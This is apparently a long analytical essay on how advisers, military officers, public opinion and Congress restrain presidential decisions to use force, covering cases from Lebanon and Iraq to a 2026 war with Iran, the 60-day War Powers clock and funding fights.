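Secretary of State Colin Powell's agreement to support the Iraq War mattered a great deal. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld were enthusiastic about the war, so outsiders learned nothing from their support. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, played a fairly restrained part. That left Powell as the senior official most likely to urge caution, and people in the United States and abroad respected him. Nobody can show that his refusal would have stopped the invasion, but it would have forced Bush to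 explain why his best-known adviser thought the war a mistake.

Karlin asks how officials judge their own influence, and how that judgment changes when a president ignores them. Powell's case suggests that an adviser who loses the first argument may decide that objecting again would achieve nothing and would get him excluded from later discussions. He then endorses a policy he doubts, and outsiders assume he believes in it.

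*Informing the Leader*, a study of bureaucracies in international crises, attributes Bush's mistaken picture of the coming war partly to his decision-making process, which limited advice from the agencies best equipped to judge political conditions in Iraq.

General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, told a Senate hearing in early 2003 that Iraq would need several hundred thousand troops after the invasion, far more than the administration planned to send. Civilian leaders at the Department of Defense publicly disparaged his estimate. Brookings' *Which Military Opinions To Listen To* calls this an egregious case, because the number of troops an occupation needs is the kind of question on which officers know best.

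Shinseki became Army chief of staff in June 1999 and retired in June 2003, after the invasion, having served the normal four years. These dates don't support the common belief, which Mathew Burrows repeats in his half of Karlin and Burrows, that the administration fired him for his frankness. But his superiors belittled his estimate and went ahead without it, which was enough to show other officers that candor might bring them the same treatment. Burrows also cites Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, whom Bush let go after he predicted that the war would cost $200 billion. The administration had projected $50 billion to $60 billion, and estimates now exceed $3 trillion.

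Shinseki gave his warning in the proper place, before the war, on a subject he understood, but it restrained no one. This was probably due in large part to timing. Congress had authorized the war months earlier, Powell had endorsed it, and legislators who had voted for it had little reason to reconsider.

### Afghanistan: a president who wanted a smaller war

Barack Obama had presented Afghanistan as the "good" war in his campaign, in contrast to Iraq, and he sent 21,000 more troops soon after taking office in 2009. Later that year his advisers reviewed the whole strategy. The military wanted a counterinsurgency campaign, which uses large numbers of troops to protect the population and build up the local government. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller counterterrorism effort. Obama leaned towards Biden's view, but he approved another 30,000 troops and at the same time announced when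 they would begin to leave.

Saunders argues that Obama reshaped the review's findings to ensure the military would support the result. He then held a meeting where all the key officials had to read the strategy and agree to it. Anyone who disagreed had to say so there, because afterwards he would expect their "wholehearted support". Obama gave the military troops in exchange for that support, a withdrawal date and a quiet Department of Defense.

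Burrows finds the decision puzzling and thinks Obama missed an opportunity to wind the war down. Obama's party controlled both chambers of Congress and briefly held sixty Senate seats, enough to overcome a filibuster. His health care law passed without a single Republican vote, so he could not have agreed to a surge in exchange for Republican hawks' votes on it. Saunders answers that Obama cared more about holding his team together, especially Robert Gates, the defense secretary he had kept on from the Bush administration. That is plausible, since a public break with Gates would have hurt a new president with no military record. If Saunders is right, hawks inside the administration can move a dovish president even when hawks in Congress have nothing to threaten him with.

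Lebanon and the Afghan review together make it hard to claim that soldiers are generally more cautious than civilians. Golby and colleagues list other examples of both caution and support for force. Powell, then the country's top officer, opposed air strikes in Bosnia in 1992, and General Martin Dempsey expressed doubts about intervening in Syria in 2013. General Wesley Clark supported air strikes in the Balkans in 1999, and General David Petraeus vigorously defended Bush's surge in Iraq in 2007.

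### What a general's opinion does to public support

Presidents go to this trouble because they think the public listens to generals. Experiments suggest that they are partly right. Golby, Dropp and Feaver's *Listening to the Generals* (2013) used a YouGov online survey of 5,500 Americans, conducted between May and July 2012, about real and hypothetical uses of force. Some respondents were told that military leaders favored the action, others were told that military leaders opposed it, and the rest were told nothing about the military's views. Opposition from military leaders lowered public support by 7 percentage points on average, while their endorsement raised it by 3, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary from CNAS, the think tank that published the study.

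On those averages, a president who turns the generals from opponents into supporters gains about 10 points. Most of that gain comes from ending their opposition, so their silence is nearly as valuable as their praise. This also helps explain why Obama insisted that his advisers argue only in private.

A seven-point drop could turn a 53 percent majority into a 46 percent minority, but officers will rarely have such a clear effect outside a survey. The survey presented military leaders as unanimous and told each respondent their view. In a real debate, officers disagree, presidents promote the ones who agree with them, and many people never hear what any general thinks. The effect was also strongest among Republicans, who in 2012 were judging a Democratic president's foreign policy. They may defer less to officers who contradict a president of their own party.

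The 2018 article drew on nearly 12,000 interviews and found the same pattern, with opposition again mattering more than support. To investigate why, it used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Military opinion mostly changed whether people thought a mission was legitimate. It had less effect on whether they thought the mission would succeed, even though success is the subject that officers know about. *Armies and Influence*, by Jost and Kertzer, similarly found that the public defers more to people with military backgrounds even on issues unrelated to the military.

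*Do Soldiers Get a Say* reports an experiment in France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States in which public support for an operation depended significantly on whether people believed that ordinary soldiers favored it. People expected willing soldiers to fight better and were uneasy about sending unwilling ones into danger.

Public opinion may also influence the officers. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, asks whether it sways unelected officials when they advise on the use of force. Most earlier research focused on elected politicians instead. Herzog (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, describes an experiment that varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike and examined how British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy jobs responded.

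If officers soften their warnings about popular wars, voters may take the softened warnings as approval and support the wars even more. Officers would then restrain a president mainly when the public had already turned against him. This matters for the whole argument about elites, because Saunders's account depends on at least some advisers saying unpopular things.

### Candor, refusal and obstruction

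Weinberger's conduct after the Beirut bombing is a hard case for anyone who welcomes this kind of restraint. Voters elected Reagan and the Constitution made him commander in chief, and civilian control of the military has to include the president's right to make a bad decision. If the people below him can quietly ignore an order they think unwise, unelected people decide when the country fights. The habit is also dangerous because it would let officers ignore orders to stop an attack as well as orders to start one.

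Karlin approves of the outcome in Lebanon but still calls the episode worrying. Weinberger was a civilian whom Reagan had appointed, so his part in it was a failure of the president's control over his cabinet. Vessey's part bears directly on civilian control of the military. Reagan's decision to keep Weinberger in office shows that he tolerated the disobedience only if he knew about it.

The usual reply is that most of what insiders do does not reduce the president's authority. An officer who tells the president or Congress that a plan needs twice as many troops leaves the president free to order it anyway. An official who resigns gives up any power to interfere. Refusing an unlawful order does stop the president, but he had no right to give it. US military law punishes disobedience of lawful orders and presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit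 a crime. Obstruction means pretending to carry out a lawful order while stalling it, or hiding facts so that the president can't make a real choice. A fair way to tell dissent from obstruction is to ask whether the president knows about the objection and can overrule it. By that test, Shinseki did not obstruct the president, but Weinberger did if Saunders's account is right.

The distinction is sound, but it restrains a president less than it seems to. Justice Department lawyers approve a president's wars in advance and courts rarely rule on them, so an order to bomb another country will seldom look plainly illegal to the pilot who receives it. The duty to refuse illegal orders does more to limit how troops fight, for instance by forbidding them to kill prisoners. Restraint on the decision to fight at all has to come mostly from candid advice.

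How candid officers should be in public is disputed. Brookings recommends that they speak publicly about a war's costs, length, risks and chance of success, but not about whether it is worth fighting. Yet a large enough troop estimate sounds like an argument against the war, even if the general didn't intend one. Golby and colleagues worry that presidents who collect military endorsements will turn the military into another political interest group. They still recommend more congressional hearings, where officers can give "measured and qualified advice" in public. Hearings would also give officers less reason to leak, but they work only if officers can expect to keep their jobs after testifying.

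### The removals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, have removed an unusual number of senior officers. Counts differ because some officers retired early without saying whether anyone had pushed them. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* lists at least 20 officers and civilian leaders who have left. The Atlantic counted at least 26 generals and admirals, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth fires top Pentagon planner as Trump mulls renewed Iran strikes*. The removals that bear most directly on advice about war include these:

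| Officer | Post | Removed | Reason the administration gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen. Charles Q. Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | February 2025 | The president should be able to pick his adviser |
| Lt. Gens. Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer | Top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | February 2025 | Hegseth wanted lawyers who aren't "roadblocks" |
| Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse | Head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | August 2025 | None in the announcement |
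| Gen. Randy George | Army chief of staff | April 2026 | "Time for a leadership change in the Army" |
| Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia | J5, the top planner for the Joint Chiefs | October 2026 | Alleged leaks of classified information |

Hegseth fired two military lawyers, according to CBS News. Some reports count three, but the Navy's top lawyer had already retired. Hegseth called the group insulated officers who "perpetuate the status quo", and in 2026 he demanded a "hard reset" of the military's legal department. He is entitled to want lawyers who help commanders find lawful ways to fight, but commanders also rely on these lawyers to tell them when an order is unlawful, which sometimes means getting in the way.

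Kruse's removal has the clearest link to an unwelcome assessment. After US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump declared that they had set the program back "basically decades". Kruse's agency made a preliminary estimate of a few months, which leaked to the press. The department later settled on one to two years, according to The New York Sun's *Pentagon Chief Fires Intelligence Director Following Iran Strike Assessment Controversy*. The agency had stated low confidence in its estimate, and Hegseth may have been angrier about the leak than the finding. Still, both estimates were far shorter than Trump's. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a "loyalty test".

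George lost his job in the second month of the war with Iran. The department's spokesman said Hegseth completely trusted the acting replacement, General Christopher LaNeve, to "carry out the vision of this administration without fault", according to TRT World's *Here's how Pete Hegseth sent a seismic shock across US military*.

Hegseth fired Sylvia in late October 2026, while Trump was weighing new strikes on Iran. An unnamed official accused the general of giving journalists classified information about Iran, Ukraine and other subjects, and said he had failed three polygraph tests. The department referred the matter to the Justice Department, and the Joint Chiefs withdrew a statement thanking him for his service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon accuses newly fired general of leaking sensitive information to the media* (2026). The official also said Sylvia was not a central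 planner of the Iran war. Other officials told The Atlantic that Hegseth had lost confidence in him and that he got on badly with Elbridge Colby, the department's top civilian policy official. These accounts may all be true, but the leak charge is still an allegation. Sylvia's predecessor, Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, had also clashed with Hegseth before leaving, as Cook (2026) reported in *Hegseth fires top military planner*. The J5 post therefore lost two holders in about a year.

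Hegseth defends the removals as accountability. He argues that the military had too many generals and that some of them cared more about diversity than about fighting. In September 2026 he claimed a 20 percent reduction "across the board", but Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026) cited department figures showing that the number of generals and admirals rose from 831 in May 2025 to 851 in July 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) described the cut as one the services had been ordered to complete by January 1. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought that trimming a top-heavy force might have merit but wanted to hear the reasoning first. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, said that Hegseth was "purging a generation of great leaders".

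In *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*, Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin argue that Hegseth is driving talented officers out and encouraging those who remain to side with one part of the country against the rest. Nancy Lacore, a vice admiral whom Hegseth fired as head of the Navy Reserve in August 2025, says that some of the remaining leaders may give him "only advice that he wants to hear". She has an obvious grievance, and International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Criticised by Fired Navy Admiral Nancy Lacore* notes that nobody has independently verified her assessment.

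The public record doesn't show that Trump and Hegseth removed these officers for opposing a war. El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained* lists the reported motives as leaks, disagreements with Hegseth, past work on diversity, and ties to General Mark Milley, a former chairman whom Trump dislikes. The reported disagreements were over issues such as putting troops on American streets and modernizing the forces. The department has confirmed only leaks as a motive.

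The removals could still make officers less candid. When the department gives no reason for a removal, other officers have to guess which remarks to avoid, and the safest course is to say little. If they knew which remark had ended a colleague's career, they could avoid it and speak freely about everything else.

Information still gets out. The day before the department publicly accused Sylvia, Reuters reported an internal military estimate that replacing the munitions used against Iran would cost more than $29 billion. Hegseth has responded to such disclosures with a task force on leaks and widespread polygraph tests of senior officials, according to Daily Sabah's *US defense chief fires senior general over alleged classified leaks*. Governments have to protect war plans, but these tests can also frighten officials out of revealing that a war is costing more than the public knows.

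Resignations over the use of force have been much rarer than dismissals. The clearest example is Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, who quit on March 17, 2026, less than three weeks into the Iran war. He said he could not support the war "in good conscience" and that Iran had posed no imminent threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top counterterrorism official Kent resigns over Trump's Iran war* (2026). Kent was a Trump loyalist and a veteran of 11 combat deployments, so his criticism should have carried unusual weight.

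But Kent also claimed that Israel had deceived Trump into the war, and he had past links to far-right extremists. Ilan Goldenberg, who leads policy work at a liberal pro-Israel group, opposed the war but said Kent's claims played on antisemitic tropes, according to NPR's *Joe Kent, a top counterterrorism official, resigns citing Iran war* (2026).

 They gave people who might have listened to him a reason not to, and the war continued.

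Two other departures do not appear to have been protests against a war. Admiral Alvin Holsey retired in late 2025 after overseeing the first US strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, but CBS News reports no reason for his exit, and Hegseth praised his record. Dan Driscoll, the civilian secretary of the Army, resigned in 2026 after months of friction with Hegseth. A source told CBS News that Driscoll was concerned about the removal of generals who had been modernizing the Army.

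After Hegseth's department dismissed her, Lacore won a House seat in South Carolina as a Democrat in the November 2026 midterms. She has said that she would vote to remove him. A week after the election, the House voted 211–204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, which delayed a decision. Lacore takes her seat on January 3, 2027, and will then vote on the department's budget.

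## What Congress can do, and the 2026 war with Iran

Lacore will join a House that has already voted three times to end the war with Iran, but those votes haven't ended it. Some political scientists think Congress can influence war without passing anything, because a president who expects trouble from Congress may decide against a war or cut one short. They think people miss this influence when they look only at laws and vetoes.

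### Party strength and the decision to fight

Howell and Pevehouse's *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* compares how often the United States used force in each quarter between 1945 and 2000 with the party makeup of Congress. It found a clear connection for major uses of force, which presidents ordered less often when the other party was strong in Congress, but no congressional influence on minor uses.

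Howell and Pevehouse later found, in *While Dangers Gather* (2007), that party control mattered most for large deployments to places of limited strategic importance. This is plausible, because legislators are much less willing to obstruct a president who wants to help an important ally than one who wants to send an army somewhere few voters care about.

This doesn't require the other party to persuade anyone, because a party that controls a chamber also controls its committees, hearings and spending bills. The resource costs it can impose grow with the number of seats it holds.

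The evidence is weaker than its 224 quarterly observations suggest, because the balance of seats changes mainly at elections. That leaves only 28 Congresses and about ten presidents to compare, so a few unusual cases could produce the pattern. Lyndon Johnson had enormous majorities and escalated in Vietnam, while Dwight Eisenhower faced a Democratic Congress for six of his eight years and was wary of land wars anyway. Unpopularity could also both cost a president's party seats and make him avoid wars, in which case the lost seats would not be what restrained him. Howell and Pevehouse tried a variety of measures and models, which helps account for things researchers can measure, such as the state of the economy, but does little to account for a president's temperament.

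In *After the Rubicon*, Kriner (2010) argues that even after a president starts a war, legislation, hearings and the national debate they provoke affect how large the military action becomes and how long it lasts. Opposition makes it more politically damaging to continue and gives the enemy reason to think that the Americans may soon leave.

Whether hearings shorten wars is even harder to establish, because the bias could run in either direction. If Congress mainly investigates failing wars, and failing wars end early, then hearings will seem to shorten wars even if they have no effect. But a long war also gives Congress more time to hold hearings, which could hide a real effect. Kriner's use of documents from the Reagan Library helps, since a president's papers can show whether his staff worried about Congress when they made a decision. But such papers cover one administration at a time,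 not the whole set of wars.

### Syria in 2013

The 2013 Syria crisis helps test whether presidents anticipate what Congress will do. That August, the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent, a year after Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line. US ships were ready to fire cruise missiles. But two days after the British Parliament's vote, Obama announced that he would go to Congress first, though he maintained that he could legally act without it. A Senate committee voted 10 to 7 to approve a limited strike, but supporters were far short of a majority in the House. When Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, Obama pursued the offer and asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote.

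Obama probably wouldn't have asked Congress to approve the Syria strike if he had thought it irrelevant. He may have wanted legislators to share the blame if the strike went badly, but his reluctance to face the blame alone would also have given Congress some influence. He already doubted the strike, though, so we can't infer from this case how Congress affects a president who has made up his mind. In April 2017, after another chemical attack, Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base without asking Congress, and he suffered little for it.

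A missile strike lasting a day or two is also the sort of small operation on which Howell and Pevehouse found no congressional influence. An analysis in Lawfare, which measures the opinions legislators expressed in more than 100,000 floor speeches over 80 years, concludes instead that informal opinion in Congress seems to constrain even the smaller operations that presidents order alone. Speeches capture more of the opinion in Congress than a count of seats does. But legislators also speak up for operations they know are coming, so some of the apparent influence may be the president's influence on Congress.

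### Nine months of votes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. Trump had not asked Congress for authorization, and he reported the war to Congress on March 2. His party held both chambers, which is when Howell and Pevehouse would expect a president to feel freest to use force.

Democrats began forcing votes to stop the war, but for two months none succeeded. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 7, and US forces began blockading Iranian ports on April 13. On April 30, the day before the 60-day limit, the Senate rejected a sixth resolution 47 to 50 (CBS News, *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*). A seventh failed by one vote on May 13.

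On May 19 the Senate voted 50–47 to discharge a joint resolution from committee so that the full chamber could take it up. The next day, Republican leaders in the House postponed a vote on a concurrent resolution, apparently because they expected to lose. The House adopted that resolution on June 3 by 215 votes to 208, according to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026). The Senate adopted it on June 23.

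The concurrent resolution to halt the Iran war was the first of its kind to pass both chambers since Congress created the procedure in 1973. Both chambers had earlier passed joint resolutions on Yemen and Iran, which Trump vetoed in his first term. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) is therefore too broad in calling the 2026 resolution the first of any kind in which both chambers directed a president to remove forces from hostilities.

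Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless" and accused its supporters of giving comfort to Iran. A White House official told Zengerle that the resolution could be disregarded because it had no force of law, had passed only because two Republicans were absent, and directed Trump to end hostilities that he considered already over. The next day, Trump criticized the Republican supporters in person at a tense lunch. Several Republicans then changed their votes, and the joint resolution that the Senate had discharged in May did not get enough votes to pass.

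The ceasefire collapsed two weeks later. Trump told Congress that "military action" had restarted on July 7, and by July 22 US forces had struck Iran on twelve consecutive nights. Eighteen American service members had died by then, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. On July 23 the House passed another resolution, 214–208, with four Republicans in favor, and the Senate rejected a separate one. The House passed a third resolution in September. The Senate rejected House measures on September 24 and November 19, the latter sixteen days after elections in which Republicans lost both chambers.

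These are the main Senate votes from the end of April:

| Date | Yes–no | Republicans voting yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | 47–50 | Collins, Paul | Failed |
| May 13 | 49–50 | Collins, Murkowski, Paul | Failed |
| May 19 | 50–47 | Cassidy, Collins, Murkowski, Paul | Went to the floor |
| June 23 | 50–48 | Cassidy, Collins, Murkowski, Paul | Passed |
| July 23 | 47–49 | Collins | Failed |
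| September 24 | 49–50 | Collins, Murkowski, Paul, Tillis | Failed |
| November 19 | 48–51 | Collins, Murkowski, Paul | Failed |

The war's opponents never had more than 50 of the Senate's 100 votes. They won in May and June because some Republicans were absent, so the White House official had a point. If the two absent Republicans had voted no on June 23, the resolution would have failed on a tie.

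There is little evidence in this record that Congress restrained the fighting. The April ceasefire came before the war's opponents had won a vote. Trump was negotiating with Iran in June, and the resolution may have made him slower to resume the war, but if so, it delayed him by only fourteen days.

### Why some Republicans switched

Anderson says the shift in the spring happened because the war was becoming less popular, Trump had continued operations past day 60, and challengers Trump backed had defeated several Republican incumbents in primaries.

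The deadline seems to have mattered to at least two senators. Susan Collins of Maine, who had opposed the earlier resolutions, switched on April 30 and wrote that the 60-day limit "is not a suggestion; it is a requirement" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lisa Murkowski of Alaska told Hegseth at a hearing on May 12 that hostilities didn't appear to have ended, given the blockade. He answered that Trump had "all the authorities he needs", and she voted yes the next day. Tim Kaine, the Virginia Democrat who led many of these efforts, said other Republicans had privately promised to reconsider at day 60, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate rejects bill to halt Iran war despite lawmakers’ growing frustrations*. Most didn't follow through. John Curtis voted no despite his pledge about day 60, and said the resolution wasn't a "serious" effort.

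The statute therefore changed a couple of votes even though the president ignored it, because it gave wavering senators a reason to switch and a date for doing so. Collins was also running for re-election, which she lost, in a state where the war was a liability, so we can't say how much of her switch was due to the law.

Senators are probably more willing to oppose a president once he has nothing left to threaten them with, though this does not explain every vote. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana lost his primary in May to an opponent Trump had chosen, then voted for both of the measures that succeeded. But he voted no in September and November, when he had even less to lose. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring after Trump had threatened to support a challenger against him, voted yes in September and no in November. He explained that a concurrent resolution "doesn't go to the president,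 so it's just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made his statement, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. He preferred to use the funding process to replenish weapons stocks and hold Hegseth to account.

Some Republicans who stayed loyal gave reasons that had little to do with whether the war was wise. In May, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, thought it best to support Trump while he negotiated with China. Trump raised the same worry in June, that open dissent weakens the president's position abroad. The worry has some basis, since the Lawfare analysis notes that foreign opponents look to Congress when they judge what the United States will do. But the argument applies in any war with negotiations under way, so a senator who accepts it will rarely find a good time to object.

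The midterms didn't produce the switches that Democrats hoped for. Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war", but resolutions against it had one fewer Republican supporter in November than in September. The House results may help explain why. Weiss (2026) reports in *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes* that seven House Republicans voted against the war in September, five of them faced voters in November, and four of those five lost. They probably held competitive seats, which would explain both why they broke with Trump and why they lost. But nervous colleagues could easily conclude that breaking with Trump wouldn't save their own seats.

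### Counting the 60 days

In his letter of May 1, Trump pointed out that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7. He concluded that the hostilities had "terminated", which would mean he had met the deadline weeks early. Presidents of both parties have used a version of this argument, which Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, calls "intermittent hostilities". Under this argument, the 60-day clock ends when a round of fighting ends, and the next round brings a new report and a new 60 days. Biden relied on it for several rounds of air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

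The clock must stop when a war really ends, since nobody would expect it to still be running if another war broke out years later. But the facts make it hard to believe that the ceasefire ended this war. A blockade works only if ships expect the blockading force to shoot. On April 19, US forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and Marines then boarded it. On May 4, the military began Project Freedom, an operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iranian forces reportedly attacked it more than ten times in two days. Trump suspended the operation on May 6 while threatening to resume the war.

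The text of the law also poses problems for Trump. It covers situations where fighting is clearly imminent, so it can apply even when no shots are being fired. The executive branch has long interpreted this to include situations where US forces face a serious risk of hostile fire. At day 60 the president must end "any use" of the forces involved, and a blockade is one such use.

Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it defensive, with no shooting "unless we're shot at first". Anderson replies that a separate operation needs a separate report. Earlier administrations that treated hostilities as intermittent filed a report after each incident, but this administration had not done so, at least in public. At the Brookings discussion, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, noted that the Supreme Court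 treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War and that the Office of Legal Counsel took the same view around the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to an essay in Just Security, the administration contradicts itself, since officials claimed that the United States had been in hostilities with Iran since 1979 but was not in hostilities in May.

Hegseth had told senators on April 30 that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". If the ceasefire paused the clock, Trump had used 36 days and had 24 left. If it stopped the clock by ending the hostilities, he was entitled to 60 new days when the fighting resumed.

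| Reading | How the days run | Day 60 | With 30 more days for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock never stopped | 60 days from the March 2 report | May 1 | May 31 |
| The ceasefire paused it | 36 days to April 7, then 24 from July 7 | July 31 | August 30 |
| The July fighting started a new clock | 60 days from July 9, when a new report was due | September 7 | October 7 |

The uninterrupted count is the best reading of the statute. Congress listed the events that can extend the deadline, and a ceasefire isn't among them. Pausing the clock seems to have no basis in the text, which doesn't say when to stop counting or when to resume. If exchanges of fire resume the count, it should have resumed on May 4 with Project Freedom, and the remaining 24 days would have run out on May 28. Starting a new clock after a ceasefire is a more familiar idea, but it gives presidents an obvious way around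 the law. JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) warns that a president could alternate between bursts of force and ceasefires indefinitely. In the extreme case, a truce of one day in every sixty would let him fight about 359 days a year.

All three deadlines had passed by the time the Senate voted on September 24. To argue that it was still obeying the law, the administration would have to claim that the July hostilities had ended too, or that its later strikes were defensive and didn't count. According to Weiss, it did describe its November strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island as defensive.

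Katherine Thompson, in the Cato Institute's *Cato Scholar* (2026), treats the ceasefire argument as a violation of at least the spirit of the law, and the institute's release calls it the latest proof that the law no longer works. Anderson is more hopeful. He notes that Trump called the deadline "totally unconstitutional" but still claimed in a letter that he had met it. A president who felt no pressure from the law could have skipped the letter, although the law is a weak restraint if a letter is enough to satisfy it.

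### What a resolution without legal force can do

Anderson thinks the June resolution may matter in law even though nobody can enforce it. Executive branch lawyers rely heavily on history to justify presidents starting wars alone, rather than claiming that the Constitution's text plainly allows it. They argue that presidents have ordered force many times without permission, that Congress has mostly gone along, and that this long practice has become part of the president's power. Anderson reasons that if Congress's silence helps create the power, an explicit objection from both chambers should weaken it. The same lawyers have cited concurrent resolutions that supported a president, so dismissing this one would be inconsistent.

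A well-known Supreme Court opinion supports the same conclusion. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running, and the Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and at its "lowest ebb" when he defies Congress's expressed or implied will. Congress can imply its will without passing a statute, so on this view the vote of June 23 moved Trump from Jackson's middle category towards the lowest.

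This is a good argument, but a court would have to agree to hear it. Judges have usually dismissed war powers cases, in part because Congress as a body had not objected to the war. Several courts have suggested that they might rule if the two branches reached a real impasse, and the June resolution is fairly strong evidence of one. The plaintiff must also have suffered a concrete injury, which almost certainly rules out individual legislators. Soldiers with orders to fight have the best claim, since courts repeatedly let service members facing deployment sue during the Vietnam War. At Brookings, Anderson suggested that Congress could pass another concurrent resolution to authorize a lawsuit in its own name.

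Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) conclude from Trump's defiance that Congress has to act more firmly, in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. Kaine reached a similar view after the November vote. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that Kaine said Congress can't make a president follow the law if he intends to break it, and that Democrats were therefore looking at the government's funding.

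### Money and the December deadline

Opponents of a war need fewer senators to block extra funding for it than to end it over a veto. Ending it over a veto takes 67 senators. Extra funding needs 60 votes under the usual procedure, so 41 opponents can block it. An essay in Just Security pointed out that early in the war with Iran, 47 senators had voted to end it. That was too few to win a war powers vote but more than enough to hold up a spending bill.

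By mid-May the war had cost more than $29 billion by one estimate, and it had drained the military's stocks of precision weapons. Trump also wants $350 billion in new spending for the Department of Defense, according to Cyprus Mail's *Congress struggles to avert US shutdown as Iran war divides lawmakers* (2026). He needs Congress much more in December than he did in February, when he could fight with weapons Congress had already funded. This is the most convincing reason to expect Congress to matter more in long wars than in short ones.

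Opponents of a war who vote to fund it risk having their votes treated as approval. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without authorization, and nearly 40,000 Americans died in the war. Congress passed emergency funding and extended the draft, as *War Powers Reform* recounts, and Truman's defenders could point to those votes as approval. The War Powers Resolution now bars inferring authorization from such votes, but the speakers at Brookings still advised Congress to add a sentence to every defense bill stating that it does not intend to authorize hostilities.

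The government's current funding expires on December 11, 2026. By the end of November, Congress had enacted none of the twelve annual spending bills, so it needs another stopgap bill to avoid a partial shutdown. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kaine have drafted a condition for that bill that would bar spending on the use of force against Iran without congressional authorization, while still allowing the military to defend itself. In exchange, Democrats would agree to billions of dollars to replace used munitions, according to *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026).

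The trade has some appeal for Republicans. Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, is exploring language that would fund new munitions but not further offensive operations, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Thune has said he'd like to think there is a "landing spot". Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican critic of the war, would welcome some distance from it. But Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, won't accept any restriction that Trump opposes, and Trump would have to sign the bill.

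Much depends on what counts as "offensive". According to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*, some Republicans want the military to remain able to attack ships and other targets to enforce the blockade. That exception would allow one of the operations most likely to restart the fighting. Even a narrower one would let the administration decide which strikes are defensive, and it has already called Project Freedom and the attack on Qeshm defensive. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, doubts that Congress could enforce any limit, because the president has constitutional powers to defend the country.

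Democrats also disagree about how far to push. Some would let the government shut down rather than pay for the war. Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, objects that a shutdown wouldn't end the war. She is probably right, at least in the short run, because troops keep working through a shutdown. The public, however, loses other services and may blame the party that forced the shutdown, which would put much of the pressure on the people trying to restrain the president.

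Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) points out that they will have comfortable majorities, but fewer than 60 senators and far too few votes to override a veto. A freestanding bill to end the war would still fail. Democrats will have to attach limits on the war to a bill that Trump wants badly enough to sign, and they will probably need some Republican votes for that too.

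Democrats will gain control of the committees and the agenda right away. If Kriner is right, months of hostile hearings should make the war harder to sustain even if no restriction becomes law. DeLauro, who is expected to lead the Appropriations Committee, wants the stopgap spending bill to last only until mid-March, so that Democrats can negotiate the next one once they hold the majority. On December 2, negotiators were discussing a bill that would run into late March. They had nine days left and had not agreed on language about Iran.

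## Force at low risk to Americans, and the word "hostilities"

In the war with Iran, legislators have American deaths to object to and a funding request to bargain over. Critics of drones and autonomous weapons fear that presidents will increasingly be able to fight without losing American lives. They argue that American deaths and troop deployments provoke opposition, so presidents who use machines to reduce both would meet less resistance and fight more often.

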